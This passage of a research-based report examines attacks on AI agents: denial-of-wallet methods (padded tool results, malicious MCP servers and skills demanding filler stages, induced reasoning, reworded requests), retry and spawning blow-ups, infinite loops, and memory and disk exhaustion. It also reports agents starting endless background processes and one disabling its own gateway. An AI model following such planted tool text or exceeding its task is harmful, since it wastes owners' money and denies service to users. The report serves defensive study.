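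Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, compared with granting everything. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%, so limits based on the task were much tighter than limits based on the job. But 23% of the test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% also includes permissions the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

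Noyan required beforehand that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission and that the predictions meet a precision target. No tested version did both. With its standard settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, while the smaller model granted an unnecessary one in 23%. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models made both kinds of mistake on another benchmark.

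For someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day, a 23% failure rate would mean about five interruptions. Software could learn to answer some of these requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicted users' permission choices with 66.9% accuracy when it had no history for them, and with 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions. But the same study found that users tend to grant too much access, so a system that accurately imitates them may too.

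### Permissions for exact operations

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a stricter approach. OAuth is the common standard for letting one application use an account on another. A user can typically give an agent permission to make bank transfers, but that permission doesn't specify the intended amount or recipient.

Under PAuth, each service receives the user's original request and works out which calls to expect, and no permission remains after the task. Suppose a user asks to pay off a quarter of a $400 balance at Citi from an account at Chase. Citi digitally signs the balance, so the agent can't alter it. Chase calculates that the payment should be $100 and accepts that amount. If the agent tries to send $101, or $100 to someone else, Chase asks the user.

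PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in the researchers' benchmark and blocked all 634 malicious calls. These results don't contradict Noyan's, because the tasks were different. Sharma and colleagues assume that the request is unambiguous. Unlike a request to sort out an inbox, a precise payment instruction largely determines the correct call. PAuth also requires each participating service to support it and use a language model to interpret requests, so a company can't introduce it for outside services on its own.

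An attacker may also try to widen the agent's permissions. Noyan acknowledges that his predictor will grant too much if planted text alters the task description. An operator can make this harder by setting permissions from the user's own request before the agent reads anything else. The service has to treat any later request for more permissions with suspicion, especially if the agent has since read an email or web page from a stranger.

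## How an attacker multiplies the cost of one task

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not how much work it does. An agent that may only search a document library can still search it hundreds of times, and its owner pays for every step. A denial-of-wallet attack harms its target by running up usage charges. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) credits Kelly and colleagues with formalising the idea in 2021 for serverless computing, where customers pay a cloud provider for each piece of work instead of renting a machine.

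Researchers usually measure the strength of such an attack by its amplification factor, which is the resources a task uses under attack divided by what it uses normally. Published factors for agents range from under 3 to over 14,000, partly because some researchers use a different denominator.

### Why an agent pays for the same text repeatedly

Suppose the context, which the runtime resends at every call, starts at b tokens, each call and its result add a tokens, and the task takes n calls. The first call reads b tokens, the second reads b + a, and the last reads b + (n − 1)a. Adding these up gives:

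Total input = nb + an(n − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. For a task with a starting context of 5,000 tokens, growth of 1,000 tokens per call and 20 calls, the total is 100,000 + 190,000 = 290,000 tokens. The context never exceeds 24,000 tokens, so the owner pays for about 12 times as many tokens as the largest context contains.

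Suppose a tool returns an extra s tokens after call k. The model reads them in each of the remaining n − k calls, which adds s(n − k) tokens. A 30,000-token result after call 2 adds 30,000 × 18 = 540,000 tokens. The total rises to 830,000, an amplification factor of about 2.9. At an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens, the task costs $2.49 instead of $0.87.

| Change to the 20-call task | Total input | Amplification factor |
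|---|---|---|
| None | 290,000 | 1.0 |
| 30,000-token result after call 19 | 320,000 | 1.1 |
| 30,000-token result after call 10 | 590,000 | 2.0 |
| 30,000-token result after call 2 | 830,000 | 2.9 |
| 20 more calls | 980,000 | 3.4 |
| 20 more calls and a 30,000-token result after call 2 | 2,120,000 | 7.3 |

An attacker gains most from a large tool result early in a long task, because the model processes that result again on every later call. Combining a large result with extra calls therefore uses more resources than the two changes would add separately.

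The formula leaves out the text the model writes, which often costs more per token than the text it reads. Zhang and colleagues use prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $0.15 per million input tokens for two models.

### How caching, truncation and summaries change the bill

Some providers store (cache) the processed form of a context and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. In the same price list, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price from Mistral and half from Groq, a company that runs other developers' models.

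If caching worked perfectly and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the normal 20-call task would use 24,000 new tokens and 266,000 cached ones, equivalent in cost to 50,600 full-price tokens. The task with the large early result would cost as much as 131,600 full-price tokens. Caching would cut the bill for the attacked task by 84%, but the amplification factor would fall only from 2.9 to 2.6, because the normal task would get cheaper too.

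Caches often work less well than this. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with 20 sessions per provider, 58% of the input on Mistral came from the cache, and caching halved the cost. On Groq, only 2% of the input came from the cache, and caching saved 0.9%. A runtime can also lose the discount by changing something early in the context, because the provider must then reprocess everything after the change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes a cost measure that accounts for long tool results and for cached text that the provider can't reuse. In a simulation of a busy service, this measure explained waiting times significantly better than a token count.

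Truncation shortens long results before they enter the context. If the runtime kept only the first 2,000 tokens of the large result, the result would add 36,000 tokens in total instead of 540,000. But truncation might also remove the line the user needs.

Summarising keeps more of the useful content. If a separate model call read the 30,000 tokens once and replaced them with a 1,000-token summary, the added input would be 30,000 + 18 × 1,000 = 48,000 tokens, for a factor of about 1.2. But the summarising model would still read the attacker's text and might follow instructions in it.

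Zhang and colleagues avoided that risk by having ordinary software extract the facts. They compared this approach with keeping every result in full and with deleting all but the latest, running two kinds of task, 12 of each, on Mistral and Groq. On tasks where a tool kept adding unnecessary text, keeping everything cost between 21% and 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that needed information from earlier results, the agent with summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other. When the runtime deleted old results, the agent succeeded in only two of 12 with each provider.

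Summaries therefore save money without ruining the agent's work, but a saving of this size does little against an attacker who can make a task dozens of times more expensive, mainly by adding calls.

### Three ways to make a task more expensive

An attacker can raise the amount each call reads, the number of calls, or the amount the model writes.

| Method | What it increases | Who can attempt it | What bounds it |
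|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent tool results | Input read by every later call | A tool's supplier, or someone whose text an honest tool returns | Length of results and number of later calls |
| Needlessly long tool-calling chains | Number of calls, and so the input they reread | A supplier of a tool or skill, or a user who words the request | Number of calls allowed |
| Induced verbose reasoning | Output the model writes before acting or answering | A user, or the author of a page the agent reads | Output allowed per call |

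These methods reinforce one another. A large tool result uses few extra resources if the task ends immediately, so an attacker who controls a tool will usually want the agent to call it again. Long reasoning also adds to the input of later model calls if the runtime keeps it in the context.

A survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, distinguishes "overthinking", where the model produces extra text that still relates to the task and eventually stops, from "unbounded drift", where it may repeat itself without stopping. Most of the attacks below belong to the first group, since the agent finishes the task but uses more resources than it needs.

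### Tool results that stay in the context

*Persistent Billable State* assumes the attacker controls a remote tool the agent is already allowed to use. The attacker needs no access to the victim's credentials, files or network. In the paper's example, a user asks for a report on data breaches, and the search tool returns a long list of partial matches with a suggestion to continue on page 2. The result has the right format and fits the task, so the runtime keeps it and the agent requests the next page.

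The researchers built six variants. Some padded every result, varied the format of results, or returned small results at first and larger ones later. Others spread the requests across several tools, asked the model for long written analyses, or adjusted the size of results depending on whether the agent kept going. The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B.

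The headline result, a factor of 14,293, comes from a session with Mistral Large. It is the session's total input divided by the input of its first call, not a comparison of an attack with a normal task. The researchers started sessions with a message of only two to ten tokens.

By this measure, the normal 20-call task above would score 290,000 ÷ 5,000 = 58 without an attacker. With the large early result it would score 166, although the attack makes the task only 2.9 times as expensive. The researchers' harmless sessions had median scores between 1 and 55, depending on the model family. For Mistral Large, the median was 23.7 in harmless sessions and about 4,337 under the simplest attack, or about 183 times as high. That ratio is a fairer indication of the attack's strength, but it is still rough because the sessions did not all do the same task.

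Among sessions with a listed price, the 69 attacks cost $0.82 on average, about 59 times as much as the nine harmless sessions, which averaged $0.014. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. The few priced sessions where the attacker asked for long written output averaged $0.29, compared with $1.43 for the simplest attack with padded results.

Across the combinations of model family and attack, scores tended to be higher when the agent took more turns and made more tool calls. Llama 3.3 70B ended all nine sessions of the simplest attack within two turns, and its average score of 22.6 was below the model's median for harmless sessions. Attacks that started small or adapted to the agent did much better against the same model.

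In another test, the researchers gave attacked and harmless sessions the same workflow of four turns and four tool calls. The attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones. Little padding could accumulate over so few calls. The large costs in the main experiment therefore seem to come from the combination of long sessions and large results, as the formula predicts, rather than from anything unusual in a single malicious result.

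### Long chains of tool calls

In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also controls an MCP server, but makes the model write more as well as read more. The server changes only the text around a tool, such as descriptions and progress messages. It tells the agent that the tool works in stages and that the agent must write a long piece of filler text at each one. After the last stage, the server returns the same result that an honest server would have returned immediately.

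The researchers used a search algorithm to find wording that kept agents working. They tested six models on 464 requests from two collections, ToolBench and BFCL, in an emulator that returned placeholder results instead of using live services. Each request needed only one tool.

The attack raises "per-query cost" by up to 658 times, according to the abstract, but this figure counts output tokens, not money. On BFCL, Mistral Large produced an average of 87 tokens per request with the honest server and 57,255 with the malicious one. The smallest increase was 65.5 times, for Seed-32B on ToolBench.

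The financial factor would also depend on the input. Suppose an output token costs four times as much as an input token, and the honest task needs two model calls with a starting context of 2,500 tokens. If the attack needs six tool calls and then a final answer, and the agent rereads all the filler it has written, the formula gives about 217,000 input tokens. Including output, the attacked task costs about 83 times as much as the honest one. With a starting context of 500 tokens, the factor is about 320. The same attack can therefore look several times stronger or weaker depending on how much text the agent normally carries.

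The paper's measurements match the claim that energy use rises by 100 to 560 times. The largest increase was from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours, for Llama 3.3 70B on ToolBench. A company that runs its own models pays for this energy directly, while a customer of a model provider pays for tokens.

### Inducing needless reasoning

*Beyond Max Tokens* also tested OverThink, an earlier attack by other researchers that distracts a model with an unrelated reasoning problem. Its results compare verbose reasoning with long tool-calling chains on the same requests. The table gives average output tokens per request on ToolBench for four of the models.

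| Model | No attack | Induced reasoning | Malicious tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 | 389 (1.5×) | 81,830 (315×) |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 1,453 (11×) | 61,354 (483×) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 638 | 8,743 (14×) | 65,273 (102×) |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 634 | 12,580 (20×) | 63,694 (100×) |

Induced reasoning had much less effect because it happened in one model call, which the researchers limited to 16,384 output tokens. In a chain of calls, that limit applies to each call separately. The comparison somewhat favours the tool server because the researchers had to put OverThink's distracting problem in the user's request, whereas OverThink normally hides it in retrieved documents.

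An attacker who makes an agent reason longer may not need to supply a tool. In *When Efficiency Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026), Ning, Zhu and colleagues planted text in web pages that made browsing agents reason at unnecessary length. Far more people can edit a web page than can get a company to install their tool. *OTora* (2026), a framework for testing agents against such attacks, is designed to increase either the agent's reasoning or its number of tool calls while keeping the task's result correct.

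### Tests in a complete agent

An emulator lacks many things that affect an agent's costs, such as installed skills, a long set of standing instructions and a shell. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a malicious skill in a working installation of OpenClaw with three commercial models. Like the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the skill makes the agent complete several stages of pointless verification before it gets a correct result. They tested the skill at three strengths, with more stages and longer filler text at the higher ones.

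| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens, under attack | Input factor | Cost factor at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | 4.2 to 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 4.0 to 5.4 |

These factors are far below those from the emulator, partly because the agents had a shell and could write a short script to produce the filler instead of writing it themselves. DeepSeek did so early on, and its input hardly changed as the required text got longer. Gemini wrote some of the filler itself before switching to a script, so it never wrote more than 1,273 output tokens per request. The cost came mainly from rereading the context at each additional step.

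The factor also depends on how many tokens the normal request uses. At the highest strength, the attack added more input tokens to Claude's request (about 250,000) than to Gemini's (about 205,000). Gemini still has the highest factor in the table, and Claude's is lower because its normal request already used more than four times as many tokens as Gemini's.

Dong and colleagues calculated costs without a discount for cached input, and describe them as upper bounds. They also report how much of the input was cached. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price for all three models, the attack at its highest strength would still multiply input costs by 16.4 for Gemini, but the factor would fall from 2.9 to about 2.3 for DeepSeek and from 5.1 to about 3.1 for Claude. Gemini's factor would not change because cached tokens made up about the same share of its input with and without the attack.

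Claude's most expensive run cost about $1.01 at list prices, compared with $0.19 for a normal request, and did not return the expected result. Its context filled up and the runtime had to compact it. A study that counted only successful attacks would have left this run out, even though the owner would still have paid for it.

Some other papers give a factor of 6 to 7 for Clawdrain. That range comes from an earlier version of the study and doesn't match the results above.

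### Changing only the wording of a request

*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, ICML 2026) studied a much weaker attacker, who can send requests to an agent but can't alter its tools. The attack rewrites a request so that its meaning stays the same but the agent takes more steps.

The researchers first tested rewrites on 17 sample tasks and had a model derive reusable strategies from the ones that worked. They then applied these strategies to 1,775 evaluation tasks in mathematics, science, medicine and other fields, using six models. They left out tasks on which the agent already reached its tool-call limit without an attack, because an attack could not make those longer.

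The attack added an average of 0.88 to 3.57 tool calls per task, depending on the model and on whether the limit was 15 or 40 calls. For GPT-4o mini, it added 2.13 calls with the 15-call limit and 1.65 with the 40-call limit. The attack also made some tasks run until the limit stopped them, and with Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of tasks that reached the 15-call limit rose by 26.5 percentage points.

The main results count calls and don't convert them into tokens or money, but the context-cost formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. Two extra calls would raise the input of the 20-call task from 290,000 to 341,000 tokens, a factor of about 1.2. If the same task normally took three calls, two more would nearly double its input, from 18,000 to 35,000 tokens. The formula doesn't include the fees some tools charge for each call or the usage of models that some tools run themselves.

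This attack makes most sense against a company's public agent, where the company pays and the attacker is one of many users. A service with a fixed monthly price would be more exposed than one that charges each customer for usage.

### How a correct answer can hide the attack

Users normally judge an agent by its answer, and these attacks are designed to leave the answer intact. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the malicious server eventually returns the honest server's result unchanged. Depending on the model and the collection, 76% to 96% of the attacked requests took the long route and still ended with a correct answer. Without an attack, 84% to 100% succeeded. The gap may overstate the loss of accuracy, because the first range excludes attacked requests that ended correctly without taking the long route.

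In *Sponge Tool Attack*, accuracy with GPT-4o mini in one agent framework fell from 52.86% to 51.23%. A user couldn't notice such a small drop from individual answers, and the company running the agent might attribute it to chance.

Even a reviewer who reads the whole record may not object, because each call appears to serve the task. Zhou and colleagues had two safety models examine the complete interactions, and the models flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. These models check for dangerous content, but the attacks produce long lists of harmless filler.

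A company that receives one monthly total for thousands of tasks may not notice a few that cost 50 times the usual amount. To spot them, it would need to know the cost of each task and what similar tasks normally cost.

A user may notice the attack even when the agent's answer is correct. In one comparison by Dong and colleagues, the attacked request to Gemini took 56 seconds longer than the normal one, with nine more model calls and six more tool calls. A user watching a chat window that displays tool calls could easily notice this, but some terminal programs show only short progress messages, and a job scheduled overnight may show nothing until someone reads the logs. Researchers who call an attack stealthy just because the answer was correct therefore leave out what the user can see while the agent works.

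### What the largest factors depend on

The four studies differ in what the attacker controls, what they count and what they compare it with.

| Study | Attacker controls | What it counts | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | Remote tool | Input tokens in the session | The session's own first call | Up to 14,293× |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | MCP server | Output tokens | Same request with an honest server | 66× to 658× |
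| *Clawdrain* | Skill and its script | Input tokens | Comparable normal request | 2.7× to 16.4× |
| *Sponge Tool Attack* | Wording of the request | Tool calls | Same task in its original wording | 0.9 to 3.6 more calls |

**Control of a tool server** clearly helps the attacker. *Beyond Max Tokens* contains the best evidence, because it also tested an attack that left the server unaltered, put the distracting text elsewhere in the context and repeated it over six tool calls. On ToolBench, that attack multiplied output by 4 to 92, depending on the model, while the malicious server multiplied it by 66 to 483. Part of the difference comes from the search for effective wording, but a handwritten version of the malicious server still multiplied output by 40 to 380.

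An attacker without a server can also do some harm, as the planted web pages and reworded requests show. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026) examined tools that send an agent into loops, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite 142 as its largest multiplication factor. That attack also works only if the agent has access to the attacker's tools.

**Missing limits** explain much of why the largest factors are so high. If an operator stopped each task after 5,000 output tokens, the record case in *Beyond Max Tokens* could not exceed about 57 times (5,000 ÷ 87). Zhou and colleagues found that limits on tokens and calls capped usage but didn't prevent the attack, which tended to use up whatever allowance remained. Limits mattered less for the reworded requests. Raising the maximum from 15 to 40 calls increased the attack's effect on three of the six models and reduced it on the other three, so most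 of the extra steps evidently didn't depend on a high limit.

The factor by which an attack multiplies token use can depend as much on the baseline as on the attack, so a model with a smaller factor can still produce more billable text. Seed-32B normally wrote 1,298 tokens per request on ToolBench and 85,037 under attack, a factor of 66. Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 on BFCL and 57,255 under attack, a factor of 658.

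An operator estimating a possible loss therefore needs both the added cost per task and the factor. Of these results, Clawdrain's cost factors of about 3 to 15 are probably the best guide for an agent with a shell and a large starting context, because the researchers measured them in a working installation, but they come from only one agent and one kind of malicious skill. An agent without a shell can't write a script to avoid producing filler, so its costs could rise much more.

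### Whether attackers use these methods

None of the four studies documents a malicious case outside the laboratory. Zhang, Xia and colleagues attacked agents on their own accounts, Dong and colleagues used their own installations, Zhou and colleagues worked in an emulator, and Li and Wang used standard test collections. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also cite a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, but an ordinary bug can also make an agent overspend, so these incidents aren't by themselves evidence of attacks.

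Denial of wallet usually earns the attacker nothing, so criminals have less reason to attempt it than to steal data. A competitor or someone with a grudge might still try it. A supplier that charges per call for its tool would have a direct financial motive, because it earns money from every unnecessary call. It could also be hard to prove that the supplier made the tool inefficient on purpose.

Each attacked task costs the victim little, so an attacker needs many of them. In the priced sessions of *Persistent Billable State*, an attack added about $0.81 on average. At that rate, the owner of an agent that performs ten tasks a day would pay around $240 more a month. A popular tool that added the same amount to 10,000 tasks a day would cost its users about $8,100 a day in total, although each user might notice only a somewhat higher bill.

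## Endless loops, used-up quotas and overloaded machines

An attack that makes an agent work needlessly long, such as the malicious server tested by Zhou and colleagues, may still let the agent finish its task. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker tries to make the agent fail or become unavailable to the people who depend on it.

These attacks use up a limited resource, which may be the steps the runtime allows for a task, the calls an outside service accepts, or a machine's memory, disk space or processor time. Running out of steps usually harms one user, but exhausting a shared quota or machine can block everyone who uses it. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) cites an early attack of this type, *Breaking Agents* (2024), which amplifies an agent's failures by making it repeat actions or perform irrelevant ones.

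### How retries multiply

Most software retries failed calls because connections drop and busy services reject requests. This causes trouble when several layers of software retry independently.

Suppose an agent looks up a customer's address in an outside service. The network library that sends the request makes up to four attempts. If all four fail, the tool calls the library again, up to four times in total. If the tool fails, the model reads the error and requests the tool again, and the runtime allows four such requests.

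| Layer | Its own limit | Requests that reach the service |
|---|---|---|
| Network library | 4 attempts | 4 |
| Tool | 4 calls to the library | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Agent | 4 calls to the tool | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 |

One lookup can therefore send 64 requests even though no layer exceeds its limit, and the runtime's log would contain only four tool calls. If each request times out after 30 seconds, the user waits 32 minutes for an error message.

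The total rarely reaches 64 when failures are occasional. If each request fails independently with probability p, the expected number of requests is (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p), which is about two when half of them fail and about ten when 90% fail. If every request fails, for example during an outage, all 64 go out, and the extra traffic may delay the service's recovery. An attacker would look for an error that never goes away, such as an input the tool can't process.

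Limits in nested layers multiply, so a limit in one layer doesn't cap the total. If the tool were allowed two calls to the library instead of four, the maximum would still be 32. If the agent had no limit, there would be no maximum, however strict the library and the tool were.

### Agents that start further agents

Some agents can hand parts of a task to new agents. If the first agent starts four others, each of those starts four, and the next generation does the same, the total is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. Two more generations would bring it to 1,365. Limiting each agent to four new ones doesn't cap the total unless the number of generations is also limited.

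Spawning agents also multiplies the retries. If all 85 agents made the failing address lookup, one user's task would send the service up to 85 × 64 = 5,440 requests. Stopping the first agent might not stop the other 84.

Agents can exhaust resources without an attacker being involved. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system, found that they readily responded to harmless requests for short tasks by starting background processes with no condition for ending. The agents also got into circular conversations with one another that used up resources.

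### Infinite loops in agents' source code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched public source code for loops without an effective limit. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which an agent's feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path leads from the result of one step back to an earlier step. "Infinite" means that nothing in the program guarantees an end, though in practice the loop may stop when the model changes its answer, the context fills up or the account runs out of money.

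One example is a virtual assistant that the chipmaker Nvidia published as a template for developers. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real one and calls the model again. Retrying once or twice is sensible, but the program sets no limit, so if the model keeps returning nothing usable, the calls continue and the context grows each time.

The attacker in this study can only send ordinary inputs, such as requests, documents and links. The attacker cannot change the agent's code, and the agent's tools are not malicious, so the attacker has to find an input that keeps an existing loop running.

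The researchers' program, IAL-Scan, analyses code without running it. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tools, stored data and limits, because a loop looks different in each agent framework. It then maps how these parts lead to one another and looks for cycles that repeat costly calls or keep adding data. For each cycle, it checks what determines whether it continues and whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

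This last check matters because a program may have a limit in the wrong place. An inner agent might stop after ten turns, but if an outer evaluator can reject its work and restart it without limit, each restart allows another ten turns. IAL-Scan also doesn't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model deciding to stop.

Hou and colleagues ran it on 6,549 Python projects built with eight frameworks. The code analysis flagged 340 possible loops, and a language model filtered out those it classified as harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each one and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because the loops had limits that the program missed, such as a framework's default maximum of three rounds.

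| What keeps the loop going | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| Further tool requests from the model | 16 |
| Messages between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| A message that starts the agent again | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated runs of an agent | 5 |

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of those examined, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers ran two other detection methods on just 264 of the projects, checked the alerts, and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The language model's filtering also varied between runs. In two repeats, it kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

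The count is also a poor measure of how easily an attacker could exploit these loops, because the researchers confirmed them by reading code. An attacker may find it hard to sustain a loop that continues only while the model returns empty answers, but much easier to sustain one that retries whenever a document fails to load.

### Tools that send an agent in circles

An attacker who supplies tools can create a loop instead of finding an existing one. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* tested 14 malicious tools whose descriptions and results directed the agent from one tool to the next and eventually back to an earlier one. Each call looked like a reasonable response to the one before. Some tools required repeated verification, some sent the agent through several stages of refinement, and others added side tasks.

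The researchers added these tools to 44 legitimate ones in Qwen Code, a coding agent, and gave it seven programming problems that every model could solve without the added tools. They ran each configuration five times and averaged the results.

| Model | Running time, normal → attacked | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 176 → 449 seconds | 10.9× |
| MiniMax M2 | 82 → 2,260 seconds | 142.4× |
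| Qwen3 Coder | 77 → 727 seconds | 22.4× |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 222 → 1,580 seconds | 5.5× |
| GLM 4.6 | 89 → 925 seconds | 101.3× |

With MiniMax M2, a task that normally took less than a minute and a half took almost 38 minutes. Several runs used up their allowance and ended without any output, leaving the user with a large bill. On one problem, GLM 4.6 used 971 times as many tokens as normal. With only seven problems, a few extreme runs like this probably raised the averages considerably.

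In a simpler agent, the same tools did different kinds of damage depending on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, most models stayed about as accurate as before but used 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, three models solved fewer than 10% of the problems when attacked. The researchers suggest that programming requires repeated checks, and that the tools could divert the agent at each one. In other cases, the agent had a correct solution but broke it when forced to refine it.

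The runtime's limits in these experiments were loose. It allowed 1,000 turns per session and chains of up to 20 tool calls per turn, or up to 20,000 calls per session. Making the model reason more briefly didn't reliably help either. Even with a method that suppresses hesitation in the model's reasoning, the attack lowered GLM 4.7's HumanEval score from 42.7% to 5.5% and increased its token use more than thirteenfold. The method shortens individual steps but doesn't stop the attack from adding more.

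### Exhausted API quotas

An agent often calls an outside service through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Most providers limit how many calls an account can make in a given period. A company's agent usually has one account for all its users, so one person's runaway task can use up everyone's quota.

Suppose a service accepts 1,000 calls an hour and counts failed ones. If each lookup normally takes one call, the agent can handle 1,000 lookups an hour. With the three layers of retries described above, 16 lookups that always fail would make 16 × 64 = 1,024 calls, more than the hourly allowance. Everyone else's lookups would then fail too, and their retries would add more traffic.

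How long this blocks other users depends on when the quota resets. A per-minute limit resets almost immediately once the loop stops, but a daily or monthly limit could leave the agent without the service for much longer. If the agent pays for calls in advance, the service may stay unavailable until someone adds money to the account.

There is less evidence that loops exhaust rate limits than that they run up costs. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of their 68 loops could run up API costs or keep a model too busy to serve others, but only five, each in a different project, could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit. They based these judgements on the code and did not measure whether users were blocked.

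### Memory and disk space that an agent doesn't free

An agent can also fill up the machine it runs on. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) examined how 20 popular open-source agents store data and when they delete it. The attacker in the study is an ordinary user of an agent's web interface. The steps this user has to take depend on how long the agent keeps the data.

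| When the agent frees the space | Example | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| After each request | Web pages loaded to answer a question | Use up the machine's memory with one request |
| At the end of the chat session | Record of the conversation | Make many requests in the same session |
| Never | Downloaded files | Make requests over any number of sessions |

Developers often keep data because they can't predict what the agent will need later. For example, a user who asks for a literature review may come back with questions about papers the agent has already downloaded.

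One agent's developers had limited each download to 30 seconds, or about 300 megabytes, and capped the number of messages per session. But the files stayed on the disk after the session ended, and nothing limited their total size. An attacker could fill a 10-gigabyte disk with fewer than 35 downloads of that size, spread over as many sessions as necessary.

The researchers built a tool called AgentDoS to find such flaws. It locates the places in an agent's code that add data to memory or the disk and works out when the agent frees that space. It then rules out places that users can't influence or where the code already limits the size. A language model writes requests intended to reach the remaining places. AgentDoS runs these requests, measures how much memory or disk space they use, and revises them until the agent stops responding or time runs out.

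It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents, and 15 of them have received public vulnerability identifiers. Unlike the loops found by Hou and colleagues, each of these flaws made a running agent unresponsive. The researchers ran the agents on the smallest machines the agents' developers recommended, or with 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space if the developers recommended none. Files that are never deleted will eventually fill a bigger machine too, though it would take longer.

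The reported detection rate of 94.7% is probably too high. AgentDoS found 36 of 38 known flaws, but the researchers discovered the two it missed by checking only 103 of the roughly 2,000 places it had not flagged. If that sample was representative, the unchecked places would contain a few dozen more flaws. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that AgentDoS may have missed about as many flaws as it found.

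Neither kind of search can replace the other. AgentDoS found nothing in four agents, but one of them was Bisheng, a platform for building agents that Hou and colleagues use as their main example of an infinite loop.

AutoGPT's developers have since limited each download to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to 1 gigabyte. The agent now also deletes the folder when the task ends, so files don't accumulate from task to task. But ten simultaneous tasks could still fill a 10-gigabyte disk, so the operator also has to limit how many run at once.

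### A program that overloaded the processor

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the processor, whereas AgentDoS covered only memory and disk space. An attacker got an OpenClaw agent to prepare and start a harmful program through several steps that each looked harmless. Processor use quickly rose from almost nothing to full capacity, and the gateway, which connects the agent to its users, lost its connection.

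This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work. Limits on tool calls or tokens wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the program created the load by itself once it was running. The operating system has to limit how many processes the agent's programs can start and how much processor time and memory they can use.

Attackers can also overload safety filters based on language models. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on four agent systems and found peak delays of 18 to 148 times the normal time.

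### How to tell an attack from a bug

Ordinary faults can have the same effects as these attacks. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found that failed tool calls could make the runtime add the whole conversation and its standing instructions to the context again. After repeated failures, the context quickly exceeded what the model could read. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* warns that tools that work well separately can interfere with one another when an agent has access to all of them, making tasks longer and the agent worse at recovering from errors.

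Deng and colleagues also describe an OpenClaw agent that disabled itself while trying to help, although nobody had attacked it. A user told the agent about a suspicious visitor to the system and instructed it to remove the risk without asking for confirmation. The agent tried to change the firewall and the gateway's settings, then shut down the gateway and failed to restart it. The user lost access to the agent, much as in the processor attack.

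To tell an attack from a fault, an investigator has to find out what kept the agent running and who supplied it. A tool that repeatedly sends the agent back to an earlier step is suspicious, particularly if its advertised job takes one call. A timeout from an honest service points to a fault. But an attacker may trigger a fault that already exists, as in the scenario Hou and colleagues studied. The developer then has to fix the loop whoever triggered it, and the operator may also have to block an account or remove a tool.

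Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill most of a machine's memory or disk and then leave. The next user's ordinary request would then push the agent over the limit and appear to have caused the crash. Investigators therefore need to know how much each user or task had stored over time, as well as what the agent was doing when it failed.

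## Detecting abuse when every call is permitted

An abused agent may not cause the failed logins or refused requests that security teams often look for as signs of a broken rule. When the customer service agent emails customers' records to an outsider, its credentials are valid and each call looks routine.

The harmful part of an attack may not appear in the text the runtime records. In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker's command arrived only after a setup script had started. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) includes a test case where the user asks Claude Code to deploy a project by running a certain tool. The tool is a compiled program, which a reviewer can't read as ordinary text, and it also overwrites one of the project's source files. The log would contain exactly the command the user requested.

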